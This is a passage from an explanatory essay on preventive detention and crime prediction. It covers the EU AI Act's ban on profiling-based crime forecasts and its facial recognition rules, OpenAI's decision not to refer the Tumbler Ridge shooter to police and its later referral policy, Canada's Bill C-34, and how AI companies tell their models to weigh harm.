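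The comparison is imperfect. A doctor can often test for an infection and estimate when it will end, but no test of comparable accuracy can show that someone will attack. The danger may also have no obvious end date, so a short detention could become a very long one. A carrier may infect people without choosing to, while an attacker has to decide to attack. This raises Smilansky's concern again, because detaining someone for a choice they have not made treats them partly as a hazard to contain. Officials can reduce the problem by first explaining their concerns to the person and giving them a chance to respond, unless a warning would make an attack more likely.

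Quarantine also suggests that the public should compensate detained people. If someone loses a month of freedom so that others can be safer, it seems unfair to make that person bear the whole burden. For the same reason, governments usually pay owners when they take land for a road. Germany pays many defendants for time in custody if a court later acquits them. But an acquittal concerns the original charge and does not settle whether the person was dangerous, so payment for preventive detention would need a different rule.

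Suppose an agency detains 100 people for 30 days each, and 20 of them would otherwise have attacked someone. If it pays every detainee $300 a day, it spends $900,000, or $45,000 for each would-be attacker. Nobody knows which 20 would have attacked, so the agency has to pay them too. Compensating would-be attackers is unattractive, but paying no one would leave the 80 harmless people uncompensated. An agency that had to pay from its own budget would also have a reason to look for milder measures and better evidence.

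People might make threats to get paid. The agency could reduce the payment for anyone who created the suspicion by deliberately threatening somebody, and pay in full when the suspicion came from a mistaken report or a statistical profile. But compensation can't make an otherwise unjustified detention acceptable, just as refunding the ticket wouldn't make it acceptable for the rodeo organisers to sue a random spectator.

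## The EU's ban on some forms of crime prediction

The European Union (EU)'s AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, includes a version of the distinction between group statistics and evidence about one person. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they create and prohibits a few uses altogether. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits some AI forecasts that a particular person will commit a crime, but police can still use AI for such forecasts once they have evidence of what that person has done.

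### What the ban covers

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban applies only if all three of these conditions hold:

- Someone puts the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
- The system assesses or predicts the risk that a human being, as opposed to a company, will commit a criminal offence.
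- The assessment rests solely on profiling the person, on their personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

Both the company that sells a system and the police force that uses it can therefore break the law. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. If software uses data on past offenders to describe a typical burglar and applies that description to somebody new, it is profiling that person. "Characteristics" is also a broad term, and the Act's explanatory text mentions nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

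The lawmakers justified the ban by saying that authorities should judge people on what they actually do, not on behaviour that AI predicts from a profile. This is close to Justice Marshall's broad reading of the presumption of innocence.

One of the Commission's examples resembles the first version of Chicago's list. In the example, a police department scores children partly by their relationships, so a child can get a higher score because a brother or a friend has a high one. The police then register the children, monitor them and refer them to youth services. The Commission thinks the ban is likely to apply in this case. The ban might not have applied to Chicago's model, which estimated a person's risk of being killed.

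The ban does not cover minor administrative offences, such as petty traffic violations. It also leaves out most companies that profile customers for their own safety or financial interests, unless the law gives them a policing task or the police ask them to make the forecast. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines don't explain how to distinguish law enforcement from national security, although a system supplied for both purposes must comply with the Act.

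### The exception for evidence

An exception to the ban lets police use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment is "already" based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The word "already" means that the facts must come first. For example, a detective who has found a suspect's fingerprints in a stolen car can then use AI to help assess the suspect's involvement. An officer who starts with a profile can't satisfy the exception merely by agreeing with it. The Commission expects the exception to apply mainly where police already have a reasonable suspicion.

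This puts a form of the distinction between forecasting and investigation into law, because police must start with facts about a criminal activity. That activity can be a plan, however. In one of the European Commission's examples, police suspect two people of preparing an armed robbery because they have taken part in dark web chats about buying weapons. The police may combine predictions about places with number-plate records of the suspects' cars. They are trying to prevent a robbery, but they are also investigating past conduct. The law therefore separates profiles from evidence of conduct, much as Thomson separated fleet statistics from individualised evidence, but it only partly separates preventing future crime from investigating past conduct.

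Other examples stretch the exception. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial may use a tool trained on criminal histories, age group, social behaviour, income and employment. The facts behind the charge concern a past crime, but the tool helps predict a new one. If someone of the same age and income hadn't been accused of a crime, the ban would protect them from a forecast based only on that profile. The different treatment is defensible because the judge has to make some forecast anyway and the defendant gets a hearing. But evidence that someone committed one crime doesn't make their income a better predictor of whether they will commit another.

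Forecasts can be unreliable even when they concern people with a known offence. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The tool relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and risked discriminating against people. The justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. In its guidelines, the Commission had cited OxRec as an example of the opportunities that crime prediction offers.

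### Which systems are banned

Four systems show where the boundaries lie.

| System | Does the ban apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each person based on nationality and debt | Almost certainly | It uses nothing except a profile |
| A map of burglary risk | No | It assesses places |
| A ranking of suspects based on physical evidence | Almost certainly not | It starts with facts about a crime |
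| A profile with one verifiable fact added | It depends on the fact | The fact must make a real difference |

The score closely resembles an example the European Commission considers prohibited, in which police predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

A crime map stays outside the ban only while police use it to assess places. Suppose it marks Northside as a high-risk area. Police can send more patrols there, but if their software also raises every Northside resident's personal risk score, it is assessing people. If it then predicts that a resident will offend based on a profile that includes their address, the ban can apply.

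The Commission gives no example of ranking suspects using physical evidence, such as DNA or shoe prints. This should be lawful under Article 5(1)(d) because it concerns a crime that has already happened, and the evidence would satisfy the exception anyway.

It is less clear whether the ban applies if police use only nationality and debt to rank everyone in a town by how likely they are to have committed last night's burglary. The Commission describes the ban as forward-looking, so it might not cover this ranking, even though using the same profile to predict a burglary would be illegal. That would be a poor result, since a profile is no better as evidence of a past crime than of a future one. But another of the Commission's examples suggests that the ban may also cover some searches for past offences. In that example, tax authorities use profiles to look for possible criminal offences in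 returns that people have already filed, and the Commission thinks the ban would normally apply. Other laws, including data protection rules on discriminatory profiling, would limit the burglary ranking in any case.

### The room left by "solely"

A police force could try to keep a banned score by adding one fact to the profile and arguing that the score no longer rested "solely" on profiling. The Commission says any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". It recommends judging each case separately and doesn't specify how much the added fact must contribute.

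Suppose a profile gives a man a 4% chance of robbing a certain shop. Police then learn that he visited the shopping centre last week. This is verifiable, but thousands of other people went there too. Even if the visit doubled the odds, the probability would rise only to about 8%. If police instead learn that he has bought an alarm jammer and photographed the shop's back door, the odds might rise fiftyfold, to a probability of about 68%, and the forecast would then rest mainly on what he has done.

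An inspector could test for avoidance by removing the added fact and running the system again. If the system still flags nearly the same people, the fact has little effect on the results. The inspector would need the code, the variables and the original data, which is another reason to require police to keep them. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks suppliers and users will have to document their decisions for similar reasons.

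A force might also have an officer approve every score without really checking it. The European Commission cites a 2022 ruling on air passenger screening, in which the EU's Court of Justice required staff to review each match individually using objective criteria. The Commission also wants reviewers to have enough training and authority to overrule the software, and to watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

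The Commission's example of software that identifies dangerous behaviour in a crowd weakens this protection. The Commission regards such software as lawful if a person meaningfully reviews its classification. But the suspicion then comes from the software, so it is hard to see how the human assessment was "already" based on facts, as the exception requires. Behaviour is better evidence than nationality, but calling it "suspicious" is an interpretation, and a reviewer may find it suspicious because the software has just flagged it. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice could read the exception more strictly.

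### Live and recorded facial recognition

The Act makes a different distinction for facial recognition, between live and retrospective use. Police use it live if they compare every visitor's face with a database as people enter a concert, and retrospectively if they search a recording afterward because of an incident there. The Commission generally treats a delay as significant, and the use therefore as retrospective, once the person is likely to have left the place.

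The rules for recordings, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, are much looser than those for live use.

| | Live use by police in public places | Searches of recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with exceptions | Permitted as a high-risk use, with conditions |
| Past crimes | Only listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
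| Future harm | Specific, substantial and imminent threats to life or physical safety, and genuine threats of a terrorist attack that are present or foreseeable | A genuine threat of a criminal offence that is present or foreseeable |
| Victims and missing people | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people | A specific missing person |
| Authorisation | From a court or independent authority before each use; in an emergency, police must apply within 24 hours | From a court or administrative authority; police must apply beforehand or within 48 hours |
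| Exception to authorisation | None | First identification of a potential suspect from facts linked to the offence |

Live use also requires a national law that permits it. Police must assess how the use would affect fundamental rights, limit its area and duration, and look only for specific people. If the authority refuses an emergency request, police must stop at once and delete the data.

Police therefore can't use live recognition to find a shoplifter, but they may search a recording for one. The stricter rule for live use makes sense, because a live system scans everyone who passes and leaves little time to check a match before officers act on it. But because a first identification is exempt, police would need no authorisation to run a shop's video against a database, the kind of search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams. This is when they are most likely to pick an innocent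 lookalike.

Police may not make a decision with harmful legal effects based solely on a match from a live or recorded search. This safeguard is useful, but the word "solely" again limits it, since the police in Williams's case could also cite a tainted line-up.

Retrospective searches can also violate other laws. In *Glukhin v Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester was disproportionate. The AI Act would not ban a search of recorded footage in a similar case, but police would still have to justify it under human rights and data protection law.

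### When prevention gets more freedom

The rules on live recognition don't consistently treat prevention more strictly than investigation. In one of the European Commission's examples, police want to use live recognition at certain places over one weekend to find a suspect whom witnesses described after several burglaries in a neighbourhood. They may not, because burglary is not on the list of serious crimes. In another, police learn that a former student is about to carry out a deadly attack at his old university, and they know which weapons he plans to use. The Commission treats this as the kind of specific threat for which a country may permit live recognition.

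The difference comes from the stakes and the evidence. Police must weigh how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be without the system against the consequences for everyone whose rights it affects. They must also consider less intrusive methods. These requirements are close to the view that only probability, stakes and intrusion matter. Detroit's rules, by contrast, seem to prohibit even an ordinary face search for someone who threatens to attack a school tomorrow.

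The Act still prevents police from using a general fear of crime to justify live scanning. They may not scan a football crowd against a mixed list of burglars, people of interest to intelligence services and vulnerable people if they have no information that any of them will attend. Police need not know exactly who will carry out a terrorist attack. If they know that a particular group is planning one at a certain time and place, they may scan for its members, provided they have the members' biometric data in a database.

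### Disputes, enforcement and delay

The argument for police use is mainly practical. Drawing partly on work by Europol, the EU's police agency, the Commission accepts that prediction can help forces with few resources detect and deter crime. It also warns that old police data can reinforce bias and reduce trust. While the EU was negotiating the Act, campaign groups including Fair Trials and European Digital Rights called for a wider ban on predictive policing.

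The European Parliament supported a complete ban on live biometric surveillance in June 2023, but negotiators agreed to exceptions that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports that the law professor Douwe Korff saw another gap in the final text. He was concerned that developers could test biometric systems in supervised trials without registering them or assessing their effect on fundamental rights, and that police might then use such systems in an emergency.

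According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states consulted saw no need to amend the list of bans yet. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 people and organisations that answered a public consultation proposed new bans. The Commission said it had too little practical experience to judge how well the existing bans worked.

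By early December 2026 there appeared to be no publicly reported enforcement case under the crime-prediction ban. This is unsurprising, because the ban took effect on 2 February 2025 but official enforcement did not begin until 2 August 2026. Before then, people harmed by a banned system could already sue in national courts. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcement.

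In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It added a ban on AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented and on child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). More important for crime prediction, it postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, including those police use, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly delayed the rules without fixing this.

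The delay makes the meaning of "solely" more important. The high-risk rules on human oversight were due to apply from August 2026 to forecasting tools that fall just outside the ban, but they have been delayed by 16 months. The delay presumably also covers the authorisation rule for searches of recorded footage, because that rule is one of the duties for high-risk systems. Until these rules apply, the main legal limits on these uses come from data protection law, human rights law and any stricter national rules.

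## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The EU's ban on crime prediction does not apply to most companies that assess their own customers, unless the police ask them to. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, routinely makes such assessments by scanning conversations for signs of planned violence. It sometimes makes a referral, which is a voluntary report of a user to the police. In June 2025 it considered referring a user in British Columbia, Canada, but decided not to. About eight months later, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

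### From the ban to the attack

Most of the established facts about June 2025 come from OpenAI, whose vice president of global policy set them out in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it had not seen "credible and imminent planning".

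Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* reports that OpenAI's test at the time was whether a user posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, says that after Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence over several days, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but managers decided against it.

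On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 or 13. She injured many other people before killing herself. Police had dealt with her before over her mental health.

After learning of the attack, OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, which confirmed this. The ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered this only after her name became public, and then told the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised in a local newspaper for not alerting the police in June.

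Telling the police was a much easier decision after the attack, because OpenAI no longer risked exposing a harmless person. In June 2025 the same conversations were far weaker evidence, but reporting them then might have helped someone save eight lives.

People still dispute who made the June decision, and no court has tested the allegations about it. The government of British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that company leaders refused, as Weichel reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), people who were at the school have filed thirty complaints alleging that officials responsible for public relations, including the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team.

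The answer affects what OpenAI should change. If reviewers thought the case met the test and managers overruled them, a looser test would not have helped, because managers could have overruled them under that test too. If everyone agreed that the case did not meet the test, the test was too strict for this case.

### A looser referral rule

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be close to violence without discussing the target, means and timing with a chatbot. Reviewers must still find an imminent and credible risk, but they can now infer it from other signs.

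Suppose a man writes that he will shoot his manager on Friday with his brother's rifle. He has given all three details: the target, the weapon and the day. Another man writes every night for a month about killing his colleagues and says he can't hold out much longer. He hasn't mentioned a weapon or a day, but reviewers could now refer him too.

O'Leary added that under the new rule, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She wrote this after the attack, so hindsight may have made the signs look clearer than they were. Her statement is also hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", since the attack came about eight months after the ban. Either reviewers now interpret the word loosely, or they would have referred the account over a danger that was not yet close.

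Imminence makes more sense as a condition for police action. Police can watch a person and step in when the danger grows. A company that bans a user loses most of its view of that person, so it can't count on getting better evidence later.

OpenAI had started changing its criteria several months before the letter, and therefore before the attack. O'Leary did not mention any second check of accounts the company had already banned. Such a check would have been an easy precaution and might have brought Van Rootselaar's account back to a reviewer's attention.

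OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the whole process:

1. Automated tools search conversations and account behaviour for warning signs. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models.
2. Trained reviewers read whatever the tools flag, together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
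3. A small share of cases gets a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

A user can appeal against a ban. OpenAI mentions no comparable way to contest a referral.

The second step adds new information, because a sentence that looks alarming on its own may turn out to be from a novel. The third step adds expertise, but the experts still have only what the user typed and did on the service, so they can't find out whether the person owns a gun.

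On 2 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI employees had pushed the company to alert the authorities more often than its usual 15 to 30 times a year, while the legal team argued for users' privacy (Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*).

The number of referrals then rose sharply. On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026). That is about 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times the earlier rate, if both figures count the same thing. The looser criteria probably explain part of the rise. More users, better detection or more violent conversations could explain the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

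### The missing figures

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Outsiders cannot judge that claim because the company has not published how many accounts staff reviewed, how many referrals proved unfounded, what the police did or how many real threats it missed. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists further gaps, including which countries received the referrals and how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

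The gaps leave room for completely different results. In the table below, all the figures except the 200 referrals are invented.

| | Accurate system | Inaccurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reviewed | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals that concerned a real plan | 60 | 4 |
| Real plans that OpenAI did not refer | 5 | 40 |
| Share of referrals that were correct | 30% | 2% |
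| Share of real plans referred | 92% | 9% |

The first system would work very well. The second would send the police to 196 harmless people, miss nearly everyone who was dangerous, and expose 50 times as many private conversations to reviewers.

OpenAI supported its claim with two news reports, the first about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The second, from a Kyrgyz news site citing the BBC, is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. Police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

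The referral may well have saved a child if the man was planning to murder his son, but if he wasn't, he lost almost two months of freedom because of it. The case is also weak evidence about the third quarter. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he must have entered it around 20 June, which means OpenAI made the referral before the quarter began.

Some of the missing figures are hard to produce, since nobody can be sure what a person would have done if the police had stayed away, but others are easy. Police could tell OpenAI whether they found a weapon, a written plan or nothing. OpenAI could check the name of every publicly identified attacker against its old accounts, much as it did with Van Rootselaar's, and publish the number of matches. An independent reviewer could reread a sample of the cases that staff dismissed.

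OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to including any of the figures above.

### Two routes to the police

The police can also get information about a user by asking for it. OpenAI (2026) sets a different test for each kind of request from American authorities. The totals below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and, for the second half of 2025, from its report on government requests.

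| Type of request | What the police need | Requests, July–December 2025 | Requests that led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Requests, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content, such as a name, email address or payment details | A subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and replies | A search warrant or equivalent | 75 | 62 | 146 |
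| Emergency | No court order, but OpenAI must believe disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The headline totals for 2026 don't separate the requests that OpenAI granted from those it refused.

The first two types of request need not concern past crimes, but detectives investigating a known crime will find it easier to get a warrant. Emergency requests concern future harm. The officer must describe the emergency, say why there is no time to get a court order, and explain how the data would help avert the danger. OpenAI disclosed data in only one of ten such cases in the second half of 2025. Ten is a small number and some of the requests may have been poor, but the figure suggests the company doesn't simply accept a police officer's word that someone is in danger.

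OpenAI can make a referral to the police without a court order, a request or an outside check. Its own staff contact the police once they decide that a risk is imminent and credible. The company made over seven times as many referrals in the third quarter of 2026 as it had received emergency requests in the previous six months. OpenAI's own referrals therefore now seem to be the main way that warnings of future violence reach the police.

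There is a good reason to treat the two routes differently. OpenAI's reviewers have read the conversation, while a company that receives an emergency request has to rely partly on the officer's account, and an officer might exaggerate an emergency to avoid applying for a warrant. But a warrant puts the evidence before a judge, who has no stake in the outcome. If staff misread a conversation and refer it to police, the first outsider to notice the mistake may be the officer who visits the user.

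A user who is referred also loses the chance to object. OpenAI normally tells users about a government demand before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this or a warning would be dangerous, but that promise doesn't cover referrals.

American law may also impose a limit. The Stored Communications Act restricts when certain providers can volunteer the contents of customers' messages to the government, with an exception for emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. But on 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, OpenAI's own policy may be the most important limit on what it volunteers.

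In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. At that rate, it makes roughly 300 of these reports for every violence referral. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it. Reviewers can also look at an image that already exists, whereas for a violence referral they have to judge what someone will do.

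### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

No law clearly requires a chatbot company to report a user who seems dangerous, and AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) calls this a growing regulatory gap. The nearest American precedent concerns therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the parents of Tatiana Tarasoff, a murdered student, sued the university. They alleged that Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at its hospital, had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her.

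The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months after the confession Poddar killed her.

The California Supreme Court ruled that therapists' special relationship with their patients gives them a duty to potential victims as well. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability for failing to protect others to cases in which a patient has made a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

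British Columbia announced on 21 September 2026 that it had filed its lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco. The province accuses OpenAI of negligence and argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It also wants money to help build a new school. OpenAI first responded with a short statement of sympathy, saying it remained committed to working with governments and police.

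In motions to dismiss the victims' suits that September, OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are and where the local police, schools and mental health services were involved (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report.

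The other part denies any duty to warn. OpenAI filed that motion some weeks before an unredacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company argues that its position is not that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It has also denied a duty to warn in a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and says it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

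OpenAI is right that the comparison with therapists is loose. A therapist meets the patient and has clinical training, and even a therapist might not be liable in California if a patient described violence without an identifiable victim. But OpenAI's employees had read the conversations and debated whether to call the police. A court could decide that a company which chooses to review its users for danger must do so with reasonable care. That would help people like those in Tumbler Ridge, although it might also tempt other companies to review less in order to avoid learning about threats.

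The plaintiffs will also have to show that a referral would have made a difference. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist did call the police, but this didn't save the victim. The RCMP might have visited Van Rootselaar, found nothing illegal and left. Or they might have combined the warning with their own records and taken it more seriously. A judge would have to decide which was more likely without inferring the answer from the fact that the shooting happened.

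Other people investigating the attack have had trouble getting information. OpenAI gave records to the police, but Sharma says it refused to give the province the chat history. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents for a separate investigation, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In her ruling on 3 December, Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep secret the conversations quoted in the lawsuits, allowing only narrow deletions. The company had cited the police investigation as a reason for secrecy, but the RCMP had not asked for it.

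### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate chatbots as well as social media, in June 2026. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, has cited Tumbler Ridge in defending it. Companies would have a duty to act "responsibly", and would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot produces harmful content and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). They would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*.

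The bill appears to leave the hardest question, when companies should contact the police, to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, which could publish guidance on it. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* says that a company could face a penalty of C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but could defend itself by showing that it had taken proper care. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* explains that the bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. OpenAI already searches for it, but a company that doesn't will seldom have anything to report.

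In its *Bill C-34* (2026) statement, Department of Justice Canada acknowledges that the bill touches on constitutional rights, including freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches.

By 5 December the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)). Parliament has mostly debated other parts of the bill, such as a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The government expects that setting up the regulator will take about 18 months once the bill passes. If it passed in spring 2027, companies might have no official guidance on referrals until late 2028.

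### The case for referring more people

Tumbler Ridge is one case, and people chose to study it because it ended terribly. But the account looked worrying even before the shooting, when about a dozen employees discussed calling the police in June 2025. The number of other accounts that prompted the same discussion but were not followed by violence is unknown. If there were five, the company's test for calling the police was much too strict, but if there were 5,000, its decision not to call looks more reasonable.

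A better argument is that the police may know things that OpenAI may not learn from what a user writes. They may know about earlier incidents, and they can find out whether there are guns in the house. A conversation that suggests a 1% risk on its own might suggest a 10% risk when combined with those facts. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had the conversations and the police had the history of mental health contacts, so each had only part of the evidence, as the CIA and the FBI did in 2001.

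Supporters can add that a referral is a mild step, because it doesn't punish or detain anyone and an officer who thinks the report is nonsense can ignore it. Under the threshold formula, a low probability is enough to justify a referral when a mistaken one does so little harm and a correct one may save many lives.

### The case against

That last argument assumes that the police respond mildly. OpenAI sets the threshold of evidence for a referral but doesn't control how intrusively the police respond. With the values used earlier (1 unit of harm for a needless interview and 1,000 for needless detention), the threshold would be about 0.1% if every referral led only to a visit. If one in ten led to detention instead, the average harm of a mistaken referral would be about 101 units and the threshold would rise to about 9%. A few heavy responses therefore account for nearly all of the harm, and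 a company that refers users in many countries can't predict how each police force will behave.

Nobody has published figures on how often referrals from AI companies lead to mistaken visits, but other technology companies have made serious mistakes with stronger evidence. According to a 2022 New York Times article, Google reported a San Francisco father over photographs he had taken of his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. Google's reviewers only had to judge existing pictures, which is easier than judging whether someone means a violent sentence.

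A looser rule might also stop people from seeking help. In his dissent in *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark argued that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that more violence would follow. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that had adopted different rules for therapists at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Such a comparison can miss other reasons homicide rates change, and the figure doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, which aren't therapists, but it is a reason to take Clark's objection seriously.

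A looser rule could prevent fewer attacks than a strict one if it made users keep their thoughts to themselves. Suppose 100 people who would otherwise attack somebody all confide in a chatbot. The conversations persuade 20 of them to get help or give up. A strict rule catches another 5 and a looser rule another 15, so the strict rule prevents 25 attacks and the looser one 35. People who stop confiding because of the looser rule are neither persuaded nor caught, so it would prevent fewer attacks than the strict rule if more than about 29% of them fell silent. If the conversations had never helped anybody, the figure would be about 67%. The argument therefore depends on whether talking to a chatbot makes dangerous people less dangerous, and there is no good evidence either way.

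Monitoring does separate harm, much of it to people whom OpenAI never refers. Making the automated tools more sensitive would expose more conversations to reviewers, while changing only the rule for referrals would not. O'Leary promised to reassess the tools' thresholds periodically. With 800 million weekly users, tools that flagged one user in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000 would give reviewers 80,000 accounts to read each week instead of 8,000. Nearly all of those users would be novelists, worried parents, angry employees and others who had no plan to hurt anyone.

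Alerting someone other than the police might avoid some of this harm, and it fits the idea of starting with a mild step. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence. It also planned to let adults name a trusted person it can contact if they may need support. But a parent or friend may be the intended victim, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and stepbrother. In such cases, it would be safer to alert a local crisis team with a nurse or social worker, where one exists.

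Legal pressure will probably push companies to refer too many users to the police. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times predicts that the bill's vague duties and large fines will make companies monitor more chats and report more of them. The lawsuits create the same incentive, because the families of murder victims can sue, while a harmless user may never learn which company sent the police. A regulator could correct part of this imbalance by making companies publish the number of unfounded referrals. It could also make them tell users about a referral once the danger has passed, as OpenAI already promises to do for many government demands.

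## What Claude and ChatGPT are told to weigh

OpenAI's staff see only the conversations that its software flags, so ChatGPT answers most questions about suspicious employees, pupils or neighbours with no human involved. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how ChatGPT should behave. Anthropic's equivalent for its chatbot, Claude, is called a constitution. Both companies also have usage policies, which set out what customers may use the models for. Most of these rules apply equally to past and future harm, but OpenAI's usage policy places restrictions on predicting crime that it does not place on investigating it.

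### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies mainly on Claude's judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. When a request could hurt somebody, Anthropic wants Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether they have consented to the risk, and how directly Claude's help would contribute. The values Claude has to balance include privacy, freedom from undue surveillance, people's welfare and the rule of law. Anthropic warns that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as intended.

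The probability here is the chance that Claude's help does harm, not the chance that a suspect is dangerous, although the two are connected. If an employer plans to dismiss everyone on a list on which 4% of the names are correct, helping to write it will almost certainly hurt innocent people. If the employer plans to offer them all a training course instead, helping does little harm.

Claude usually can't check who is asking, so Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response for the whole group. Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude to find out who runs an anonymous account that insulted them, and 50 of them would harass the owner. Claude should probably refuse them all, because it can't tell which 50 would do this and the other 950 gain little from knowing the name. If they instead asked how to respond to the insults, Claude could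 help all of them.

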